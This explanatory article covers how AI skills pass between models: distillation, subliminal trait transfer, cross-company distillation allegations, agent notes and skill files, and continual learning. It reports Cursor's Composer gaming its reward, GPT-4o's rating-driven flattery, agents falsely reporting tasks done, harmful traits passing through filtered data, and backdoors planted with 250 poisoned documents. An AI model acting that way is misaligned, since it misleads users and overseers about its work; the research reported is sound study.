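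*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* reports that a student model with 0.6 billion weights outperformed its teacher, which had eight billion, on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The teacher scored 64.5%. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student collapsed partway through training and never caught up with the teacher. The experiment covers only this narrow kind of puzzle and doesn't separate what the student gained by imitation from what it found through its own attempts.

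Repeated distillation without enough selection or fresh data can lead to model collapse, in which the models' outputs become less varied and less accurate.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on things that nobody intended to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud and his colleagues instructed a language model to love owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl about 12% of the time, while the copy trained on the numbers did so more than 60% of the time.

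Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. The numbers also passed on a tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers filtered out those with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

A simplified example helps explain why a common starting point matters. Suppose training the teacher to favour owls slightly raises one of its weights, which also has a small effect on the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by raising the same weight, which will also make it favour owls more. As with merging, this works only if the weight has the same function in both models.

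For small changes, the argument works for a whole network. Let δ be the list of differences between the teacher's weights and the starting weights, and let J be a table showing how strongly each output responds to each weight. On any given input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number that includes the step size. To see whether the step points toward the teacher, multiply it by δ, weight by weight, and add up the results:

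δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for one small step. They also showed the effect in an image network, where they trained the student only to match some extra, meaningless outputs on pictures of random noise, without any digit images or the teacher's probabilities for the digits. The student then recognised more than half of a set of handwritten digits.

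A model can learn traits from a closely related teacher that people might not find by reading the training data. Human teaching has nothing quite like this, because no two people start with the same brain. A developer that uses one model to train its successor could pass on a fault in material that looks harmless. The risk should be smaller between companies whose models started from different weights, although any model can still learn a trait from text that openly expresses it.

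### Distillation between companies

A company can use distillation to copy skills from a competitor's model by querying it, without stealing its weights. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. OpenAI's terms of service forbid using those outputs to build rival models. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment for Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies*. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically.

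Anthropic made the most detailed early allegation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

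Outsiders usually receive only text from a rival's model, and many developers also hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers step by step. It also says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Like on-policy distillation, grading gives the student model feedback on its own attempts.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of R1's training samples, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims. The companies also did not take equal shares. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, or between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length. If the allegation is accurate, it is therefore much more significant for MiniMax and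 Moonshot than for DeepSeek.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about distillation that named six Chinese companies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' strategy for developing models.

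On 30 September, OpenAI published details of another campaign. It said activity began on 1 July and rose sharply later that month, to 16,000 requests over two days. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI eventually found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

In October, the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* identifies the new models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*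 says that Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. It adds that the Astra reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and that nobody has published server logs or training data to confirm them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these claims, but they can also see account records that outsiders can't. Their evidence may well be enough to show that large-scale querying took place, but it is much weaker on how much the querying improved the final models, because Anthropic and OpenAI can't see how those companies trained their models.

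### The open-model lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This lag is a rough measure of how quickly a level of ability spreads between companies by any route. It is longer than it takes to copy a file, but far shorter than it takes to train a surgeon.

The lag doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because developers of open models also read published research, improve their own methods and buy more computing power. Some distil with permission, and others build on models that competitors have released openly. Closed developers may finish a model long before they release it, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

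CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if programming and scientific skills are easier to extract, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on skills that customers pay for. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the largest scale, and outsiders have neither the data nor the original models.

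Anthropic said in October 2026 that its latest defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90–99%. If distillation were keeping the followers close, the gap might be expected to widen afterwards. But according to sources cited by IBTimes UK, the restrictions pushed Chinese companies toward OpenAI's models instead, so a steady gap could mean either that distillation matters little or that the companies switched to distilling OpenAI's models.

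## Passing on skills through written notes and shared memory

Copying, merging and distillation all give the receiver new weights. While weights stay fixed, agents mostly pass on experience in a much older way, through writing. (An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act, for instance by clicking links or running code, and that returns the results as text.) One instance writes down what it has learned, and another reads it. The note doesn't change the second instance's weights, so the program has to supply it again in every session where it is needed.

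*Voyager* (2023) describes an early example, an agent that played the video game Minecraft. Voyager saved the working programs it wrote in a library for later use. It found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as rival agents. It was then moved to a new world with an empty inventory and given three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. Without the library, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts, so on these tasks the library could save time but hardly raise the success rate. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of 12 attempts when it had Voyager's programs.

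### From an attempt to a written lesson

Many lessons are advice rather than programs. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes a way to write, store and reuse such lessons for agents that use websites. After each task, a language model reads the log of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded. The model then writes a few lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself, which is a strategy if the attempt succeeded and a warning if it failed. A program stores these lessons. When a new task arrives, the program looks for similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

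One lesson in the study was about finding information on a particular user. At first it was little more than advice to look for the right navigation links. After later attempts, the agent added a reminder to double-check identifiers, then advice to use the site's search and filters to avoid missing anything, and finally a step for comparing the results with what the task required.

The table gives success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites such as an online shop. The middle column shows an earlier method, which saves routines only from successful attempts.

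| Model | No notes | Saved routines | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

The saved routines barely helped two of the three models. ReasoningBank helped all three, and part of its advantage came from the lessons it drew from failures. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from failures were added. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results, so the method seems to work even when a fair number of verdicts are wrong.

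A growing store of lessons eventually needs editing, and the editing can erase lessons. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote all its notes after every task in a set of simulated apps. After 60 tasks, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached with no notes.

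Their own method keeps the notes as a list of separate items. One copy of the model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns these into new items. An ordinary program then adds the items to the list, removes duplicates and counts how often each has helped or misled the agent. Because no step rewrites the whole list, a single bad summary can't erase it. On the same apps, the method raised the average score from 42.4% by up to 17.1 points.

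### Skill files

Since late 2025, developers have increasingly packaged such knowledge as skill files. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples, that an agent can open when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public sources, including some duplicates. The instructions typically run to about 1,200 tokens, which a person can read in four minutes.

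Li and colleagues gave 18 combinations of model and agent program the same 87 tasks with and without skill files that experts had selected. Each file had to cover a whole class of problems and could not contain the answer to the task. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 percentage points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7, probably because the models could already carry out most of the procedures without the files. In one task, detecting network intrusions, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

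Short files raised success by 19.0 points and medium-length ones by 21.5, while exhaustive documentation raised it by only 0.7. Performance fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In some of these, the procedure in the file was needlessly heavy or replaced a better one that the model would have used without the file.

Agents that wrote and then used their own skill files scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did without files. Some never opened what they had written, and some followed mistakes they had written down confidently. Writing the files also took effort away from the task. These agents wrote their files before solving the tasks, so they had no fresh experience to record, whereas ReasoningBank's lessons came from finished attempts.

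Li and colleagues gave the agents suitable files. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills instead. When the collection lacked the skills experts had selected for the tasks, the agents' results dropped close to those they achieved with no skills.

*CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for materials science and chemistry that is meant to accumulate skills. With GPT-5, the agent solved 93.3% of 116 research tasks, while a version that wrote its code once and ran it solved 35.4%. But the researchers switched off the agent's memory for this test, so the difference came from searching the web, inspecting software and correcting errors within each task. A simpler agent that could search and debug solved 89.7%.

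The evidence that CASCADE reuses stored information comes from one demonstration. While the agent was calculating the voltage of a lithium battery material, a scientist told it to derive one crystal structure by removing lithium from another, instead of fetching it from a database. CASCADE saved this advice, retrieved it in a new conversation and extended the calculation to three more models of the forces between atoms. The lesson came from a person, and Huang and colleagues did not report how the second conversation would have gone without the memory.

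### When notes go out of date or unused

Even a correct note can become harmful when the service it describes changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, let agents complete a task with a simple online service, such as a calendar, and then changed one detail of the service without announcing it. In one case, the researchers renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests that used the old name but ignored that field, so it saved the event with nobody invited.

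In some tests the service's documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for example whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents with valid experience of the service always succeeded in these tests, while those with no experience succeeded 63% of the time and those with outdated experience 23% of the time. With full documentation, inexperienced agents succeeded in at least 88% of tasks. Agents with outdated experience still failed more than half the time, even when the tool description included the current field name. The agents with outdated experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, and in 347 of 348 failures they reported that the task was done.

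The problem affected conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and skills, and it grew with more experience. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the saved result after each action worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Several of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest models may check more often.

Agents don't always benefit from shared notes, sometimes because they fail to use them. In a pilot test in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents running on the older GPT-4.1 mini failed about half the time to act on a correct fact in their input. *REM* (2026) reports that simply giving coding agents a relevant past experience left their success rate unchanged, even when the researchers made sure the experience was the right one. The same memories helped agents of moderate ability and hindered the strongest. According to *Memory Tax*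 (2026), turning logs of past tasks into strategies can help with web tasks, but for tasks that involve other software tools, several such methods did worse than showing the agent the logs of similar tasks.

### A chain of note-writers

None of these tests shows how much of an agent's knowledge gets into its notes. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one, a screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The lamps indicate how to set the dials, one button starts a timer, and the other works only if the dials are right and the player has first made one further move. Each playthrough, which Liu calls a life, lasts until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or ends the game by breaking a rule. The agent scores zero to five marks for its progress. The starting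 position changes from one life to the next, so a memorised sequence of moves is useless and only the rules carry over.

The rules of every game fit into 300 characters. A fairly weak model reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without help and in 95.8% with a 300-character note by the game's designer. Liu then compared a single agent, which played eight lives and remembered them all, with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. After its life, each agent in the chain wrote a 300-character note for the next agent, which received no other information about earlier lives.

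All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain was about as good as the single agent had been after four lives, and for the other two, after three lives or fewer. The chains lost between 19% and 48% of the single agent's gains from experience. Additional tests with GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where this loss was largest, show where it arose.

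| What the player has from earlier lives | Average score in lives 5–8 |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, written from the records of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full records of all earlier lives | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier lives | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the full records did as well as an agent that had played every life, so replacing the agent caused none of the loss. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. Picking the ten worst games exaggerates the effect, but across all 56 games, access to the records still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost.

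Liu explains that agents write down conclusions, and some rules take several lives to work out. Until then, the evidence is a set of observations that no single agent can interpret, so nobody records them. Builders of TEA lasers were in the same position when they kept a lead short without knowing that it mattered. The notes fit this explanation. Agents in GPT-6.1 Sol's chains kept a correct fact from the previous note 89% of the time, but added a missing one only 14% of the time. Almost nothing was lost in games that the model could solve within two lives.

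Asking for a different kind of note, such as a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, made little difference. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised the score on the ten games from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the agents had room for observations they could not yet explain. The two strongest models lost a smaller share of what they had learned than the other four, and their losses were mostly in harder games.

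People may do better than the AI players in Liu's study. Its design follows a 2021 experiment in which chains of eight people, each with two lives in an unfamiliar video game, learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But the people had twice as many lives each as the AI players and played different games, so a direct comparison would need people to play Liu's games.

### The saxophone argument

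The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks notes have a more basic limit. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time and then writes notes for the next beginner, who reads them, tries to play and adds more notes. Patel argues that nobody will play well on the first try, however long the line of students gets, because "at some point, you have to accumulate the experience into the brain." He concludes that AI systems won't do whole jobs as competently as people while they can only leave text files for their next session.

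He is surely right about the saxophone, because playing it takes tacit skill in the lips, breath and fingers. A network with fixed weights has a similar limit, because a note can only draw on what those weights can already compute. The weakest model in *SkillsBench* improved by only 4.1 points with the same files that raised the average by 16.6 points.

But a new instance of a language model is already skilled, like an experienced saxophonist who stands in for a colleague and needs to know which songs the band plays and in what key. Much of what a new employee learns consists of similar details, such as where the files are or which customer wants a phone call before delivery. A few sentences can pass these on, as 300 characters did in Liu's games.

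An agent can also run the programs it reads. Voyager could use a stored program at once, whereas a human beginner can't play a piece of music just by reading a program that plays it. A skill folder could also contain a small trained network, such as one that detects faulty parts in photographs. This would pass on a tacit skill, but by copying weights, which supports Patel's point about text.

The difficult cases are skills that depend on many faint cues and have no known rule or program, such as judging which research idea deserves a year of work. Liu's games can't show whether notes could convey these skills, because every game had rules short enough to write down. Most jobs combine both kinds of skill, and none of these studies measured how much of each they require.

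A model with a longer context can take in more text at once, so a newcomer can read the full records instead of a summary. In Liu's games, reading the full records removed the whole loss. But an agent that processes a million tokens a day fills a million-token context in a day, and a thousand such agents together fill it in under a minute and a half. The model also has to reread the records in each session. Each reading takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on the same text, so three sessions take about as much as one round of training, unless the program stores the intermediate results.

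Better retrieval makes a large store more usable by selecting the relevant part, but the tests in *REM* and *Experience Rot* show that it can't make an agent act on what it receives. It also doesn't help much when an agent has to compare several old records to discover a rule, because nobody knows yet which records to retrieve. For the kind of skills Patel describes, the remaining option is to update the model's weights from use.

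### Knowledge outside any one model

Notes have some advantages over weights. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, point out that people and programs can read explicit knowledge, correct one piece of it without retraining anything, combine pieces, test them against new data and trace them to their source. They can also move this knowledge to an unrelated model. The skill files in *SkillsBench* helped models from eight companies, whereas merging usually requires models with a common origin and distillation requires a round of training for each student model.

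Gao and colleagues propose a shared layer of knowledge that belongs to no single model and outlasts all of them. Each record in it would have five parts:

κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ)

Here c is the content and f its form, such as text or code. C lists the conditions under which the content holds, π gives its origin and supporting evidence, and ρ gives its status, including whether somebody observed it or only inferred it. In the calendar example, c might be "put participants in the guests field" and C the version of the service. The conditions should also separate facts about the world from advice that suited an old model, so that a stronger successor doesn't inherit workarounds it doesn't need.

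Agents from different organisations would add records and use one another's. Before agents used the records, other models would merge duplicates, correct errors and draw general rules from particular cases, while keeping links to the evidence. Gao and colleagues consider this step the bottleneck. They predict that in large, changing stores with many contributors, improving it will bring more benefit for the resources used than adding records or lengthening contexts.

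Their paper is a proposal and doesn't test this prediction, though it calls for a comparison with agents that work directly from the raw records. Liu's results support keeping the evidence, since summaries of summaries lost so much. *Experience Rot* suggests that recording the conditions won't be enough, because agents with outdated experience ignored the current field name even when they were shown it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that tries to address this by linking each lesson to its source, so that an agent can check during a task whether the lesson applies. A wrong lesson in a shared store can mislead every agent that retrieves it, but a person who finds it can delete it in seconds. Removing one from a model's weights usually takes further training.

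## Learning from deployed copies

An agent that relies on notes starts every session with the same weights. Dwarkesh Patel, whose saxophone example illustrates that limit, expects far more from a model whose weights change as it works. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he imagined copies of one model doing different jobs across the economy and merging what they learn, so that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". He thought such a model might quickly become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

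Six months later, Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* added a possible mechanism, which he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches.

This idea requires each instance to learn lastingly from its own work, and a program to then combine many instances' lessons without losing much of them. The robot fleet that packed phones met both requirements, but only for a handful of tasks, and with people recording whether each attempt succeeded. Patel's claim concerns ordinary jobs, where nobody scores most of the work and many lessons apply to only one workplace. He describes a biologist who doubted that AI would soon learn to tell whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a network to do this would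 be easy. Patel agrees, but points out that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of other small tasks. People are valuable because they learn these tasks without anyone building a training program for each.

### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

The best-known obstacle to the first requirement is catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models.

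The problem appears even in a network with two weights. The network multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight, then adds the results. Task A has inputs of 1 and 0 and a target of 3, so training sets the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 0. Task B has inputs of 1 and 1 and a target of 5. Both weights affect the error on task B equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount until they add up to 5.

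| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Output for A (target 3) | Output for B (target 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| After then learning B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Weights that solve both | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The network had enough capacity for both tasks. It lost task A because nothing in the data for task B indicated that task A depended on the first weight.

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In this example, training on both tasks together gives weights of 3 and 2. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and his colleagues continued training a language model with ten billion weights on a new collection of text, while replaying a small share of the old. The model did as well as one trained from scratch on both collections, with much less computation. But replay requires keeping the old data, and customers may not allow a company to keep theirs.

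Other methods limit how far important weights can move. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and his colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, trains on the new task with an added penalty:

loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, F is zero for the second weight, so training again ends at 3 and 2. A network trained this way on a series of Atari games kept several of its skills, but it did worse overall than ten separate networks, each trained on one game. As lessons accumulate, more weights become important, so fewer are free to change.

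A third approach freezes the original weights and trains added ones. This protects the old skills as long as the program uses the additions only for the right tasks. The most common version for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Transformer compares to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. It suits small changes, but no reasonable number of added weights would teach the model an entirely different subject. Leaving a LoRA module on for every task can also interfere with what the model learned before.

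In 2025 Jessy Lin and her colleagues measured that interference. They gave a model a large table of memory slots and, for each new batch of facts, changed only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Performance on an older set of questions then fell by 11%, compared with 71% when the model learned the same facts through LoRA and 89% when training changed all the weights. LoRA also adds weights and freezes the rest, as a reader discussing *The Continual Learning Problem*, Lin's blog post about this work, noted. The main difference is that Lin's method changes only a few of the added weights for each batch. Lin has since co-founded Engram, a company that aims to write lessons into models' weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she says that developers currently deal with the problem mainly by managing the model's input.

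Google has proposed changes to the network itself. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights during use when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested learning, which Google published in November 2025, divides a network into parts that change at different speeds, so that the fast parts can absorb new information immediately while the slow ones preserve what the network has already learned. Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard networks on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights and nobody tested whether it could acquire new skills in real use. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

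Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This method keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network to random values. But its published tests mostly concern a different problem, that networks trained for long enough become worse at learning anything new. In one series of image tasks, a conventional network's accuracy on the current task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline, but the tests did not measure how well the network remembered earlier tasks.

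Continual learning already seems worthwhile for narrow uses. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch need maintenance. Over five years, Bosch introduced 25 product configurations, and its machines produced too much sensor data to keep all of it for retraining. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included a separate model for each configuration. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for businesses, argues that no known method lets a general-purpose model keep learning without damaging its existing abilities, and that this pushes developers toward narrow expert models. Baseten's business would benefit from narrow models, but the published results mostly fit its argument.

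### Learning from a single encounter

A model that forgets nothing still has to learn the lesson first. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the largest models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The estimate leaves out most of what people see and do. Models also need many exposures to a fact to store it reliably, as the tests with made-up biographies showed, whereas an employee who hears once that a customer wants a phone call before delivery will usually remember it.

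In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that current models learn too little from each example and are worse than people at judging whether their own work went well. He considers both weaknesses a matter of degree, because reinforcement learning could in principle use the same cues a person does, such as a colleague's reaction or a visible mistake. He also expects developers to make up for slow learning with more computing power and practice.

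A model can get more practice from a single encounter by training on material that another model writes about it. The Russian edition of *Inc.* describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which one language model turns new information into practice articles, questions, and right and wrong answers, and another trains on them. To make sure the facts were new, the researchers invented them, including a football World Cup won by Brazil in 2034. After this training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions about the invented events correctly, compared with 53.73% for one of the best alternative methods. It sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as the wind speed in a hurricane, and looking them up in a database worked better. Nobody has yet tested Synapse on a continuing stream of real news.

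### What companies had released by late 2026

Some developers expected continual learning to arrive quickly. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying in August 2025 that it may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In June 2025, Patel gave an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In reply, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* gave the same odds for the end of 2028, arguing that AI would by then be speeding up AI research.

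As of late November 2026, no major developer appears to have released a flagship model whose weights change as people use it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the month's releases as separately numbered versions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff of June, so at launch it lacked more than four months of events. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) describes continual learning as still "entirely explicit", meaning it works through text files that a program feeds to the model. Patel (2026) said on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 still "can't be my video editor".

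This supports OhmyNews' objection to Hinton's comparison of digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. OhmyNews argues that the public will think this describes the chatbots they use, which learn nothing lasting from a conversation. Hinton's comparison does describe how copies train together before release, but it is a forecast when applied to released models.

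OhmyNews also doubts that companies could afford to train on everything their users write. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says that 30–50% of a developer's computing goes to running models for users. Training once on all the text those models process would take about three times as much computing as running them, or very roughly 90–150% of the developer's current total. That would be expensive but not impossible, and a developer could train on only a small, informative part of the text.

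### Cursor's retraining from use

The company Cursor already trains models on users' reactions and releases new weights several times a day. Its code editor includes Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with one key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain and colleagues, 2025).

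They explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward therefore learns to stay silent when the programmer would probably reject its suggestion. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

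The method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, much as OpenAI Five needed fresh games. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the gain came mainly from leaving out bad suggestions. This makes the tool less distracting, but it is a much smaller change than learning a new occupation.

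Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. A program collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor releases the new version only if it passes tests for forgetting and other faults. In an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and they waited 10.3% less time for answers. These are the company's own figures, reported without margins of error or the number of cycles that produced the improvement.

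Composer also learned to exploit its reward. At first, the training program discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid command, for instance to read a file. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided bad scores. After the engineers fixed this, Composer began to ask more questions and make fewer and fewer edits, because it could lose points for a bad edit but not for asking a question. This continued until the engineers changed the reward.

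Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. That works when users can recognise bad work, but users can also reward a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

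Cursor meets both of Patel's requirements in a limited form, since the lessons last and one model learns from all its users. But the feedback contains little information. Even if each of Tab's 400 million daily requests produced one full bit, a yes or a no, the total would be 50 megabytes a day. The feedback also teaches the model what users in general prefer, whereas Patel's video editor would have to learn what works for one show. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

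### Other people's lessons

A model that learns from the public can learn things its developer would not want it to learn. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* asks how a company would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase that they could later exploit. Planting one may take little data. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger models needed no more than the smaller ones. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. The documents were also part of the models' original training, and continual updates could be easier or harder to poison. Tests before each release, like Cursor's, would catch many accidental faults but could easily miss a response that appears only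 after a secret phrase.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI also assume a single fixed model. Patel suggests that governments inspect developers monthly or quarterly instead of testing each model before release.

Privacy also limits pooling. A law firm that lets a shared model learn from its files may expose its clients' secrets, and it helps train the copies its competitors use. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to customers who share their sessions and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. Firms with the most valuable methods would have the most reason to refuse, so the shared model might learn least about the work where its lessons would be most useful.

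Users' lessons can also conflict. OhmyNews asks what happens when one server's experience calls for lowering a weight and another's calls for raising it. Such conflicts occur constantly in ordinary training, and averaging usually deals with them. If a bank wants every software change documented and a start-up wants none documented, a network can learn both habits, as long as its input shows which company it is working for. Otherwise, it will learn a compromise that suits neither.

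Giving each customer separate weights would avoid the conflict but could require much more computing. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than about 2,400 requests at once with the same weights. A large company might generate that many, but a single user with a personal version could need over 100 times as much computing per answer. Small added modules would avoid most of this extra computing because many users could share the main model. Their usefulness depends largely on whether a few added weights can store what a model learns on the job.

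### What the millionth copy adds

Patel himself expects diminishing returns. He writes that the first thousand copies of a model working as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth copy would often find something important that the others had missed. He suggests improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies, so that each tenfold increase brings a similar proportional gain.

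A simple calculation shows what this depends on. If each copy has a chance p of meeting a certain situation in a day, the chance that at least one of N copies meets it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

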